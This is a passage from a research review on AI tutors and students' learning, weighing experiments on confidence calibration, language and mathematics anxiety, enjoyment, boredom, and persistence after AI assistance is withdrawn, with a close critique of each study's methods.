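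Bias can be zero even when a student's forecasts are inaccurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose Ines gives herself a 0.8 chance of solving each of five equations that she then fails, and a 0.2 chance for each of five that she solves. Her average forecast and her success rate are both 0.5, so her bias is zero, but she was more confident about the equations she failed. It therefore helps to compare forecasts with results separately for the problems a student felt sure about and the ones she didn't.

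Overconfidence among AI users also proves little without a comparison group, since many people are overconfident without AI. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Kruger and Dunning in which students in the bottom quarter placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high.

### The high-school experiment in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues (journal version 2025), is the largest experiment to ask students about their own unaided work. It tested GPT Base, an assistant that gave answers, and GPT Tutor, which had guardrails. Both ran on GPT-4. Nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school took part in the autumn of 2023, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

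Each session began with a teacher reviewing a topic on the board. Students then worked through practice problems with one of the two AI tools or with only their books and notes. Afterward they took an exam without books, notes or laptops, and each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned the tools by class, and the main analysis covers only classes to which the school had randomly assigned students. Both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades, and independent graders marked the work.

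During practice, students without AI earned 28% of the available marks. GPT Base raised this to about 42% and GPT Tutor to about 65%. Press reports usually quote these as gains of 48% and 127%. In the exam, students who had practised without AI scored 32%, while those who had practised with GPT Base scored about 27%, a relative drop of 17%, or roughly 0.2 SD. GPT Tutor made no detectable difference to exam scores.

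Bastani and colleagues think, with decent evidence, that students used GPT Base as a crutch. The most common message in that group was some version of "What is the answer?" GPT-4 answered these problems correctly only about half the time. Its logical mistakes lowered practice scores but did not detectably lower scores any further on the matching exam problems. If students had been studying the faulty solutions, they should have repeated the mistakes on the exam. Today's models make far fewer such mistakes, but students can still copy their solutions without studying them.

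After each exam, the researchers asked students how much they had learned and how well they thought they had done. Students with GPT Base gave about the same ratings as students without AI, although they had done worse on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor rated their exam performance about 0.13 SD higher than students without AI did, but they had not done better. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the lead author's university, even high-achieving students who used AI were too optimistic.

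This survey is more convincing than most because the students had just spent up to half an hour working alone. One weakness is that students rated their exam performance on a scale from "Excellent" through "Average" to "Very Poorly", which invites them to compare themselves with their classmates, who had all used the same tool. A student with GPT Base who called her performance average may have been right about her own class. Such comparisons can't explain why students with GPT Tutor rated themselves higher, and they are less of a problem for the question about learning. The survey also can't be used to calculate how biased the students' ratings were, because no student stated a chance of success.

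Students in both the GPT Base and GPT Tutor groups also said they would give up more exam time for AI help than the comparison group would, about two minutes more for GPT Base and nearly four for GPT Tutor. They seemed to know that the tools made problems easier, but the GPT Base group apparently didn't notice how much less they had learned.

Students may overrate their learning because people judge it by how smoothly the work goes. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* argues that easy-to-read explanations from AI tutors make students feel they understand, and that students give high ratings to features that spare them a struggle. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes the more general finding that learners overestimate their understanding when they practise with support they won't have in the test. If this is the cause, a better-designed chatbot would not necessarily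 fix the problem. Students who used GPT Tutor still overrated their performance, even though it withheld answers.

### Who gets the credit?

Bandura argued that success builds less self-efficacy when people credit it to outside help. An AI tool could therefore leave students doubting themselves if they credit the tool with their success, or make them overconfident if they take credit for what it did. There is some evidence for both effects.

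*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes studies in which relying on outside systems makes people overestimate what they know and mistake supplied information for their own competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four.

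In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Shaowei Ren (2026) tested 342 Chinese undergraduates on 24 short problems in logic, data and the credibility of claims. Everyone first gave an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group then gave a final answer alone, and another consulted ChatGPT first. A third group consulted ChatGPT and, before deciding, had to answer three questions, including one that asked for their own reason for the answer.

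Final confidence averaged 68.4 in the group working alone, 76.1 with ChatGPT, and 72.3 with ChatGPT and the reflection questions. Accuracy was 65.8%, 72.4% and 75.1%. Confidence was therefore 2.6 points above accuracy in the first group, 3.7 above in the second and 2.8 below in the third. Students with ChatGPT were barely more overconfident than students working alone, but only about work they did with its help. Ren didn't test how confident or accurate they would be on the same problems without it. If their confidence stayed at 76 and their accuracy matched the 65.8% of the group working alone, they would be about ten points overconfident.

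The small average gap also hides a real problem. When ChatGPT's advice was wrong, students followed it 62% of the time, and the reflection questions cut this to 40%. (ChatGPT was right on only two-thirds of the problems, which is surprisingly low for a 2026 model, so students elsewhere may meet bad advice less often.)

Ren then told students whether they were right and asked how much their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task had contributed to the result. Those with ChatGPT tended to credit themselves for correct answers and blame the AI or the task for wrong ones. The reflection questions halved this bias, from 0.42 to 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment has no equivalent figure for students without AI, and people take credit for success and make excuses for failure in many situations. The results are therefore better evidence that a brief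 pause to reflect reduces the bias than that ChatGPT causes it.

*Optimized but Unowned* (2026), an experiment about personal goals, found the opposite pattern. People whose goals an AI had written felt less ownership of them, less commitment to them and less confidence that they could achieve them. The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with low general self-efficacy, who the paper argues are also the most likely to ask for such help. The loss was still substantial among people with high general self-efficacy, and their general confidence did not detectably protect them from doubting that they could reach an AI-written goal.

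*The New Social Image* (2026) reports a small workplace experiment in which people felt more self-efficacy when the AI was more competent, but less when it was more proactive. Neither experiment involved tutoring, but together they suggest that a capable helper doesn't necessarily make people feel less capable, and that the problem may start when it takes over work they want to feel is theirs. A student who asks for a hint and finishes a proof herself can fairly call it her own, but she would find it harder to feel that way if the AI gave her the complete proof.

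If some students credit themselves and others credit the AI tutor, average confidence could stay the same while both groups become less accurate in judging their own ability. This is a good reason to report each student's predicted and actual results as well as the averages.

### Is the confidence still there afterwards?

It is unknown whether a gain in confidence lasts, because none of the single studies measured students' confidence weeks after they lost access to the tool, and neither of the large reviews gives a separate figure for such follow-ups. Rojas's last survey came at the end of a semester in which the AI section had used AI throughout. Chen and colleagues gave the tool to their comparison group after the second midterm, which was fair to the students but ended the comparison.

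The Turkish students took four exams without help, and on average over the four sessions their ratings did not match their results. Bastani and colleagues don't report whether the mismatch shrank by the fourth exam, so we can't tell whether taking the exams corrected any false confidence.

There is much better evidence that confidence rises while students have the tool. Half a standard deviation is a plausible estimate for university students, with a smaller gain for school students, although part of the gain may be confidence in the tool or the result of weak comparisons. The most relevant evidence on accuracy is still the Turkish experiment, which points toward overconfidence with both kinds of tool. Students with the answer-giving assistant did not notice a loss, and students with the guarded tutor believed they had gained when they had not. The size of the error, as defined by the bias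 formula, is still unknown because none of these studies asked students to estimate their chance of solving particular problems alone and then had them try.

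## Do AI tutors change how students feel about a subject?

Students often find practice with an AI tutor less frightening or less dull than ordinary practice. Few researchers have asked whether students also come to like the subject more, so the answer is mostly unknown. Researchers have also studied some feelings far more than others. *Learner emotions in AI-assisted English as a second/foreign language learning*, a review of research on English learners, lists 15 studies of anxiety and 13 of enjoyment, but only three of boredom and one of interest.

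### Anxiety about speaking a language

Speaking a new language means making mistakes aloud, often in front of classmates, so practicing privately with a chatbot could plausibly reduce students' anxiety. A standard account traces foreign-language anxiety to nervousness about communicating, fear of tests and fear of other people's opinions. A chatbot should help most with the last of these, but there is no obvious reason it should make an oral exam less frightening.

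Results from trials are mixed. *Research on the impact of artificial intelligence on EFL learners' foreign language anxiety* (Wang, Cui and Pan, 2026) describes one study in which two weeks with Google Assistant made teenagers less anxious about speaking English, and another in which 12 weeks with the chatbot Replika improved students' speaking without necessarily making them less anxious. So neither longer practice nor better speaking guarantees less anxiety.

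Meta-analyses look more encouraging, but they rarely separate anxiety from other outcomes. In *Can generative AI really improve language learning?*, Saarela, Gunasekara and Kumarage (2026) summarise their analysis of 51 studies, which found large gains in a group of outcomes that included confidence, lower anxiety and self-regulated learning. Because these outcomes were combined, the fall in anxiety could be anywhere from large to negligible. They also warn that many of the studies were short and relied on students' own reports. A smaller meta-analysis of 23 studies, presented at a conference in April 2026, found a gain in affective outcomes of 0.44 SD, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.78. This was about half the gain in academic outcomes (0.82 SD).

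In *Artificial intelligence-assisted speaking in Spanish as a foreign language*, Miao and Hu (2026) followed 69 Chinese university students through a 16-week beginner Spanish course. Thirty-five students did two five-minute speaking tasks a week with TalkPal AI, a conversation app. The other 34 did ordinary classroom speaking activities with the same instructor and topics. All the students rated their feelings on a five-point scale in weeks 4, 10 and 16. The table shows the average ratings in weeks 4 and 16. The last two columns compare the two groups' changes, measured in standard deviations of the week 4 ratings.

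| Feeling | With the app | Without it | Difference in change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 2.87 → 2.72 | 2.87 → 2.90 | −0.25 SD | 0.094 |
| Enjoyment | 3.49 → 3.79 | 3.43 → 3.52 | +0.36 SD | 0.096 |
| Boredom | 2.12 → 1.91 | 2.21 → 2.29 | −0.44 SD | 0.035 |
| Willingness to speak | 3.32 → 3.68 | 3.15 → 3.32 | +0.28 SD | 0.085 |

Anxiety fell slightly with the app, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The interviews suggest why the fall might be small. One student found practice with the app fun and less stressful but added, "when I think about the oral exam, I still get worried". This fits the idea that a chatbot removes the audience during practice but doesn't change the exam. In Pekrun's terms, mistakes in the exam still matter as much as before, even though mistakes with the app hardly matter.

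The study has two weaknesses that affect all four rows. Miao and Hu assigned whole classes, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also treat week 4 as the starting point, but the 32 tasks, at two a week, would have filled all 16 weeks. Students with the app had therefore probably used it several times before they were first asked how they felt, and any early effect would be missing from the results.

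### Anxiety about mathematics

There is less evidence on mathematics. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Effectively Enhance Students' Mathematics Learning Outcomes?* (2026) pooled 22 studies and found a gain of 0.30 SD in non-cognitive outcomes, half the gain in mathematical skills (0.60 SD). The non-cognitive gain just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the true average could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6 SD. Very few of the studies measured any non-cognitive outcomes. The category also combines mathematics anxiety with self-efficacy, motivation and study strategies, so the 0.30 SD figure is not an estimate for anxiety.

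*Inteligencia artificial generativa y aprendizaje matemático*, a review of research on generative AI and mathematics learning, is more positive and reports that mathematics anxiety fell consistently in three cultural contexts. The two reviews could both be right, since anxiety could have fallen while other non-cognitive outcomes stayed the same. But agreement between studies is weak evidence if they share a flaw. Second-hand accounts of single studies may also be unreliable. The meta-analysis cites Yoon and colleagues (2024) for a fall in anxiety among primary pupils, but elsewhere it cites the same work in connection with mathematical proof and university students.

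*Interactive Artificial Intelligence Assistants for Reducing Mathematics Anxiety in Primary Teacher Education* (Babicová, Jablonský and colleagues, 2026) surveyed trainee primary teachers in Slovakia. The trainees were on a course about teaching arithmetic and had an AI assistant called the Didactic-Arithmetic Coach and AI-generated podcasts. Those who thought the assistant gave them more academic support also tended to think it had eased their anxiety more. The survey's design can't show whether AI reduces anxiety, though Babicová and colleagues conclude that support from the assistant reduces stress in the moment, which in turn reduces mathematics anxiety.

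All of these measures are the trainees' own opinions. A trainee who likes the assistant will probably call it useful and say it calmed her down, even if she is as anxious as before. Another may really be calmer, but because the course was well taught. Trainees asked how much their anxiety has fallen must also remember how anxious they were, and those who feel fine now may remember it as worse than it was. Adding a third rating, of stress in the moment, doesn't solve these problems. A fair test would measure anxiety before and after the course in trainees randomly assigned to either the assistant or some other help.

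It would be worth testing whether AI tutors reduce mathematics anxiety, because a teacher's own unease with the subject can spread to pupils. Babicová and colleagues note that theories of mathematics anxiety emphasise a sense of control, clear procedures and the chance to make mistakes safely. A patient tutor can offer all three during practice, so some effect is plausible. However, students may lose that sense of control in a closed-book test, where they don't have the tutor. According to the meta-analysis, fear of mathematics also often rests on beliefs about oneself built up over years. A few weeks of help with exercises may not change those beliefs.

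### Enjoyment and willingness to speak

Enjoyment is partly independent of anxiety, and a student can feel both in the same conversation. In the Spanish course, enjoyment rose in both groups and rose more with the app, but the difference was again too uncertain to rely on. One student said the app was hard to enjoy at first because completing the tasks took all their attention. This may be why the groups differed so little by week 10. Beginners may need enough Spanish to hold a conversation before they can enjoy one, even with an app.

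Language teachers care about enjoyment partly because they hope it makes students more willing to speak. Miao and Hu emphasise that students with the app were significantly more willing to speak Spanish in week 16 (p = 0.039), but nearly half of that gap already existed in week 4. The change over the term is a fairer comparison, and it was not significant.

Among students with the app, those whose enjoyment rose more also became more willing to speak, with a correlation of 0.43. Changes in anxiety and boredom had no significant link with willingness. Students who noticed their Spanish improving may have both enjoyed it more and wanted to speak more, even if enjoyment had no effect of its own, so these results don't establish that teachers should aim for enjoyment and worry less about anxiety. The same problem affects *A study on the correlation between the perception of intelligent college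 English*, which surveyed 960 students once and found that those who thought better of AI were more willing to communicate in English.

Results outside the classroom are also mixed. Saarela and colleagues found especially strong effects when learners used AI informally, for instance as a conversation partner at home. An earlier meta-analysis of 15 studies of informal use found significant gains in English proficiency and self-regulation, but not in motivation. The strong effects of informal practice may therefore be mostly on language skills.

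### Boredom with the tool and after it

The clearest result in the Spanish course was for boredom, which fell among students with the app and rose slightly among those without it, a difference of 0.44 SD. Even this evidence is modest. Miao and Hu tested four outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely, and their overall test of whether boredom changed differently in the two groups over the three dates was not significant (p = 0.092). The estimates are also too imprecise to show that the app helped with boredom more than with anxiety or enjoyment.

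Novelty doesn't explain the timing of the results well. If it had been the main cause, the gap between the groups should have been widest early on, but it was widest in week 16, when the app was no longer new. By then, one student had begun to guess its replies and said that "the novelty had worn off". However, the first questionnaire came only in week 4, so an early burst of interest could have gone unrecorded.

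Boredom may also affect how students judge the tool. According to *Learner emotions in AI-assisted English*, students who are more bored with English tend to consider chatbots less useful for practising speaking. If so, a voluntary chatbot would attract the students who need it least.

Miao and Hu measured boredom while students still had the app, and the results may differ once people go back to working alone. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reports four experiments that Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports*. The 3,500 participants did tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review for a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second one alone, while others did both alone. After using ChatGPT, people's intrinsic motivation, meaning their wish to do a task for its own sake, fell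 11% and their boredom rose 20%. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who aren't fully in charge of a piece of work feel less connected to it.

These were office tasks, not school subjects. Few people write performance reviews for pleasure, so their motivation may be easier to reduce than a student's interest in biology. The percentages can't be compared with effects in SD without knowing how much people's answers varied. The drop also appeared on the very next task and could fade within hours, since writing an email may simply feel duller just after a machine has written something for you.

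Still, students often make this switch, from a chatbot in the evening to pen and paper in class. The chatbot could make a student less bored with her homework but more bored in the lesson. Neither Miao and Hu nor Wu and colleagues measured both effects. A study of college English writing suggests that how students use AI matters. Those who used it to support their own writing had more intrinsic motivation than students in the comparison condition, even after the analysis adjusted for their initial motivation.

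### Interest in the subject

Interest is the feeling most relevant to Ines, who plans to drop mathematics, but researchers have studied it least. *Factors influencing learners learning interest when using AI chatbots-assisted math leaning* describes a similar gap in university mathematics, where research has dealt mainly with teachers' attitudes and with who adopts the technology.

*Exploring the impact of ChatGPT on college students' mathematical creativity*, by Zhiwei Liu, Li and colleagues, compared students who used ChatGPT on a mathematical creativity task with students who did the task without it. The students with ChatGPT were more interested in the task, but that doesn't show they were more interested in mathematics. Similarly, Asher and colleagues' guarded tutor had a clear effect only on interest in the session.

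The same question hangs over most of the results on feelings. The table shows what people in each study actually rated.

| Study | What people rated |
|---|---|
| Miao and Hu | Speaking activities in class, which for one group included practice with the app |
| Babicová and colleagues | The assistant and the relief they felt from it |
| Zhiwei Liu and colleagues | One creativity task |
| Wu and colleagues | An office task done without AI |
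| Vu and colleagues | The tutor |

In the Spanish course, Miao and Hu told students with the app to rate their enjoyment of AI practice, while the others rated ordinary activities. They acknowledge that the two groups may have been rating different things. The app took up about ten minutes of a two-hour class. Students could have found those ten minutes lively and the rest of the class as dull as before, and the averages might look much the same.

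In the table, only Wu and colleagues' results concern work that people had to do after the AI was gone, and that work wasn't a school subject. For Ines, the most informative measure would be whether she drops mathematics.

### Does it matter who gives the encouragement?

A chatbot can write replies as encouraging as a good teacher's. To see whether students respond to them in the same way, Vu and colleagues kept the teaching as similar as they could and changed whether the tutor was labelled a person or an AI. Each of 27 students from introductory programming courses had two text-chat sessions of about half an hour, in which they had to explain in plain English what short pieces of Python code did. The students believed that one tutor was a person and the other an AI, but the same researcher typed the replies in both sessions. To explain the "AI" tutor's slow replies, the researchers told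 students that it deliberately left them time to think. From the eleventh student on, the researcher typing the replies didn't know which label the student had seen.

Students rated the "human" tutor somewhat higher than the AI. The median score for relatedness, which covered whether the tutor cared about them, was 19 out of 24 for the human and 16 for the AI (p = 0.038). Enjoyment was 11 out of 12 for the human and 10 for the AI (p = 0.048), and support for autonomy was 29 out of 36 for the human and 27 for the AI (p = 0.079). Competence scores were equal. Because they made four comparisons, Vu and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the differences met that threshold.

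With only 27 students, this result doesn't show that the label makes no difference. Several students also said the supposed human sounded like an AI, and if they doubted the label, that would have reduced any real difference. The interviews are clearer, although the researcher who analysed them had also been the tutor.

Eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care. One objected to the AI typing "haha" because it wasn't actually laughing. Four said the human motivated them more, but five felt more pressure or anxiety with the human. One student felt able to make "so many mistakes" with the AI because it wouldn't judge, and another didn't want to overwhelm a person with questions. Some found the pressure useful, and one said that knowing a human was there made them try harder.

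Miao and Hu's students were divided in much the same way. One was less nervous with the app because no classmates were there to give puzzled looks. Another preferred talking to real people because it felt more meaningful.

Both reactions may have the same cause. A student fears a tutor's judgement and enjoys a tutor's praise when the tutor's opinion matters to her. If she believes that nobody is there to form an opinion, she may worry less about wrong answers but also take less pleasure in compliments. This would make it hard to design an AI tutor that fully removes the fear without making praise less rewarding. Making the tutor seem more human might make its praise more rewarding but bring back some of the fear.

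Some students distrusted praise from computers before chatbots existed. Vu and colleagues describe two experiments that Lipnevich and Smith published in 2009. In the first, students received detailed feedback on their essays and believed it came from either an instructor or a computer. The supposed source had little effect on how well they did. In the follow-up, some who believed the feedback came from a computer discounted its praise because they assumed it was programmed to give everyone the same compliments.

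That assumption was sensible in 2009. A modern chatbot can praise the exact line that a student got right, which answers part of the old objection. But more recent experiments support the rest of it, finding that people rate identical messages as less empathic and supportive when they think an AI wrote them. Even suspecting that an AI was involved can lower the ratings. Findings on trust are less consistent, and in some studies people trusted feedback more when they thought it came from an AI.

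Praise also contains information, which may keep more of its value when the tutor is labelled as an AI. One student in Vu and colleagues' study valued the AI's "nice thinking" because it meant they were on the right track. Another, who had started with little confidence, said the AI's compliments made success seem possible. Both needed to believe the praise was true, but not that the tutor cared. A tutor that praised every attempt would lose this advantage too, because students would rightly assume that it says the same to everybody.

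## Do people give up sooner after using an AI assistant?

In class, Ines now leaves blank the kind of equation she would once have spent half a page trying to solve. A few minutes with an AI assistant may affect adults in a similar but milder way. Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments, gave some of them an assistant, took it away and counted how many problems everyone skipped. In all three, the people who had used AI skipped more, although in the largest experiment the difference could easily be due to chance. It is less clear that they skipped more because they had become less persistent.

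### How the experiments worked

In Experiment 1, 354 adults solved fraction problems online for a fixed $2.60. The researchers randomly assigned 191 of them to have GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The other 163 worked alone. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. In both groups, people who submitted a wrong answer were shown the correct solution. The problems started out about as hard as 3/5 + 1/4 and got harder, eventually taking three steps to solve.

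The sidebar then disappeared without warning. The instructions had mentioned that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Both groups finished with the same three problems, without help. The skip button was available throughout, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

Experiment 2 repeated this with 667 people, who first solved three easy fraction problems alone. The comparison group also had a sidebar, with worked solutions that everyone had already seen, so both groups lost their sidebar when the test began. Experiment 3 gave 201 people reading questions instead. Each question asked how the writer of one short text would respond to another text that disagreed with it. People answered one question alone, then five with or without AI, depending on their group, and then three more alone.

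The table shows results on the last three problems as shares of all the problems in the test. The first figure in each pair is for the AI group. The shares of wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the shares solved and skipped.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly | p for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 307 | 0.57 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 0.031 |
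| 2, fractions | 585 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.239 |
| 3, reading | 168 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.008 |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in every experiment. The differences in skipping were small in absolute terms. Each person had three problems, and the AI group skipped about one extra problem for every 11 people in Experiment 2 and about one for every five in Experiment 3. Most people skipped none, so the averages depend on a minority.

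A free skip button gives a fairly clean measure of giving up, because nobody has to skip to protect a score or a payment, but the measure is crude. Someone who works at a problem for three minutes and then skips it counts the same as someone who skips it immediately. Someone who has given up can also type any fraction and move on, which counts as an attempt. In the reading experiment, the researchers counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, since nobody could have read the texts in that time, but they describe no such rule for the fractions.

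### The people who dropped out of Experiment 1

Experiment 1 has a serious flaw. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But the AI group could use the AI on those problems, so people who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 25% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group. The newsletter writer Health Nerd argues that this makes the experiment useless in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?* (2026).

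A rough calculation suggests that the flaw could explain the whole difference between the groups, both in skipping and in correct answers. If the AI group had lost the same share of people as the comparison group, it would have lost about 42 of the 185 who remained. Those 42 would be enough to produce the difference if they skipped half of the test and solved almost none of it. That assumption is extreme, but not absurd for people who can't solve three of 12 fraction problems.

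Grace Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and designed Experiment 2 to avoid it. They removed people who had failed all three easy problems at the start, when nobody had AI. The exclusions were nearly equal, at 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the comparison group. The gap in skipping shrank from nine percentage points to three, as one would expect if uneven exclusions had inflated the first result.

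Experiment 3 used the same repair and found a clear difference, but it was the smallest of the three. The AI group skipped roughly 20 of its 255 test problems, and the comparison group skipped two or three of 249. When the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size, its skip rate fell from 0.08 to 0.06. The difference between the groups was still significant (p = 0.019), though removing two people moved the average uncomfortably far.

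### Pooling the three results

No single experiment is large enough to settle the size of the effect, so it helps to combine them. In standard deviations, the differences in skipping were 0.25, 0.10 and 0.42. Inverse-variance pooling gives more weight to the more precise results. For an effect *d* and groups of *n₁* and *n₂* people, the approximate variance is:

**variance = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ × n₂) + d² / (2 × (n₁ + n₂))**

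The weight is 1 divided by the variance.

| Experiment | Group sizes | Effect (SD) | Variance | Weight | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 and 122 | 0.25 | 0.0137 | 73 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 308 and 277 | 0.10 | 0.0069 | 146 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 85 and 83 | 0.42 | 0.0243 | 41 | 17.2 |
| Total | | | | 260 | 50.0 |

The pooled effect is about 0.19 SD (50.0 ÷ 260), with a standard error of 0.062 (1 ÷ √260) and a 95% range from 0.07 to 0.31. Without Experiment 1, the estimate is 0.17 SD (0.03 to 0.31). Both estimates assume that AI has the same underlying effect on fractions and on reading. Allowing the effect to differ between the three experiments gives a pooled estimate of about 0.22 SD, with a wider range of 0.05 to 0.40.

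So the extra skipping is small but probably real. But pooling the results can't show why people skipped or remove a bias that all three experiments share.

### Did taking answers cause the skipping?

At the end of Experiment 2, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most had mainly taken answers from it.

| Use of the AI | People | Skipped | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
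| Mainly for answers | 189 (61%) | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| For hints or clarification | 82 (27%) | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Not at all | 37 (12%) | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Comparison group, no AI | 277 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

People who took answers skipped significantly more than the comparison group (p = 0.033) and more than those who asked for hints (p = 0.019). People who asked for hints skipped no more than the comparison group. These results could mean that answers reduce persistence and hints don't, which would support the use of guarded tutors, but they don't establish it.

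But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted to finish quickly probably asked for answers and also skipped more problems afterwards. Grace Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison need not be causal. They also point out that all the groups had solved and skipped similar shares of the three easy problems at the start, but three one-step fraction problems are weak evidence of who will persist with harder ones.

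The people who didn't use the AI solved 89% of the final problems, while the comparison group solved 77%. The assistant can't have taught them to do better, because most of them never sent it a message. They were probably better at fractions or more determined from the beginning, in ways that early test missed.

If AI affected only the people who took answers, the overall gap of three points would imply a gap of about five points among them (0.03 ÷ 0.61). That estimate would be as uncertain as the overall result, which wasn't significant. Testing whether hints are safer would require an experiment that assigns some people to an assistant that gives only hints and others to one that gives answers.

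### Less will or less practice?

During the first part of each experiment, the comparison group practised while much of the AI group copied answers. Grace Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people get better at them with practice. If practice did improve people's skill with fractions, the AI group started the test less skilled, and some of its extra skips may have come from people correctly judging that a problem was too hard for them.

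In both fraction experiments, the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, exactly repeated an earlier one, so practice gave people a direct advantage. People in the comparison group had worked on it themselves a few minutes before and had seen the solution if they got it wrong. Someone who had pasted in GPT-5's answer would have had less to remember.

Health Nerd makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the lower solve rates mostly result from skipping, since a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In the reading experiment, skipping explains only about half of the gap in solved problems. Dividing the solved share by the attempted share shows that the AI group got about 83% of its attempted problems right, compared with 90% for the comparison group. That lower accuracy could mean less skill or more careless guessing.

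The reading results are better evidence than the fraction results that people became less willing to persist, because five multiple-choice questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading. However, the test questions had the same form as the practice questions, and the comparison group had worked out how to handle those on its own, so practice may still have given it an advantage.

In Experiment 2, the researchers also compared only the people who had solved all three easy fraction problems at the start, which should reduce differences in skill. The AI group still solved less of the test (0.78 against 0.85), but it skipped only slightly more (0.07 against 0.05), and that difference was not significant (p = 0.47).

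The instructions are another possible cause. In Experiment 2, the researchers encouraged the comparison group to use pen and paper and take their time, but encouraged the AI group to use the AI however they liked. When the AI sidebar was removed, the comparison group probably had some work on paper, while the AI group may have had none. In Experiment 3, the researchers again advised only the comparison group to take their time. A fair comparison would give both groups the same advice just before the test.

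### Online workers with nothing to lose

People in these experiments earned the same whether they solved every problem or none, so skipping was the fastest way to get paid. This makes the skip rate sensitive to small changes in motivation, but a poor guide to what people do when results matter. A student in an exam has a reason to keep trying even when she would rather stop. *Designing Against Deskilling*, which tests ways to make people rely less on AI, cites experiments in which people used external reminders less when using them earned fewer points. Paying for correct answers in the final three problems might reduce or remove the difference in skipping.

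Taking a tool away may also annoy people, regardless of how using it affected them. Health Nerd compares it to handing out calculators and collecting them before the end, when it would be unsurprising if people tried less hard. The sidebar in Experiment 2 was meant to address this, but losing three worked examples is very different from losing an assistant that can give every answer. Warning people beforehand or reducing the help gradually would show how much of the effect comes from the sudden loss.

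Health Nerd also suspects that many people in the comparison group secretly used ChatGPT in another window. If so, they could keep using it on the three problems at the end and had no reason to skip them, while people in the AI group may not have bothered to open a new window for only three problems. Secret use is easy. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, and found that the models could do most of them accurately at negligible cost.

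In the fraction experiments, though, the comparison group solved only about three-quarters of the test. GPT-5-level help should have brought them close to full marks, so most of them probably worked without it. The objection is harder to dismiss for the reading experiment, where the comparison group solved 89% and skipped almost nothing. Repeating the experiments in a supervised room would settle the question.

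These findings all concern adults after a session of about 15 minutes. Children, or students who expect to need the skill next week, may react differently. Grace Liu and colleagues warn that months of daily use could have much larger effects. That could be true, but the effect appeared within ten minutes and might fade as quickly. Three problems are too few to show whether people recover after working alone for a while.

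### Two proposed explanations

If AI does reduce persistence, Grace Liu and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that the assistant changes people's sense of how long a task should take. After people watch GPT-5 finish a problem in seconds, spending two minutes on one with a pencil feels slow, so working alone seems more of a burden. Each use of the AI would then make the next one more attractive.

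If this explanation is right, people should find unaided work more tiresome even when they know they can do it. The effect might spread to unrelated tasks, so that someone who had used AI for fractions would also give up on a crossword sooner. A slower assistant should have a smaller effect. The explanation fits the experiments by Wu and colleagues in which people found an office task more boring after using ChatGPT for the previous one.

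People may also overestimate how much time and effort AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) concludes that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. In one of its studies, 498 people each did four tasks with the option of asking a chatbot. A hidden timer recorded how long they took, and they rated their mental effort after each task. Someone who believes that a chatbot would halve the work has more reason to resent doing it alone, even if the true saving is tiny. Timing people and having them rate their effort after the AI is taken away would directly test the first explanation.

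The other proposed reason is that people who rely on AI lose the chance to learn what they can do themselves. They don't find out that they can solve a two-step fraction problem, for example, so they give up on one they could have solved. If so, their estimates of their chances of success should become less accurate, mainly for the kind of task they had help with. Whether people try a problem before asking for help should also matter more than how fast the assistant answers.

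A difficulty with this second explanation is that poor self-knowledge can make people too confident as well as too cautious, and only excessive caution leads directly to more skipping. The students in the Turkish school experiment overrated their learning or their exam results after using AI. People who overestimate themselves should be more willing to start a problem, although they may stop sooner if it is harder than they expected.

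*Designing Against Deskilling* gives the explanation some indirect support. It found that feedback aimed at people's knowledge of their own performance led them to hand less work to an AI. But asking for less help is different from persisting without it. Grace Liu and colleagues measured neither confidence nor how much effort each problem seemed to take, so their results can't distinguish between the two reasons. In a further experiment, researchers could ask people before each unaided problem how likely they think they are to solve it and how long they expect it to take.

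### What other experiments add

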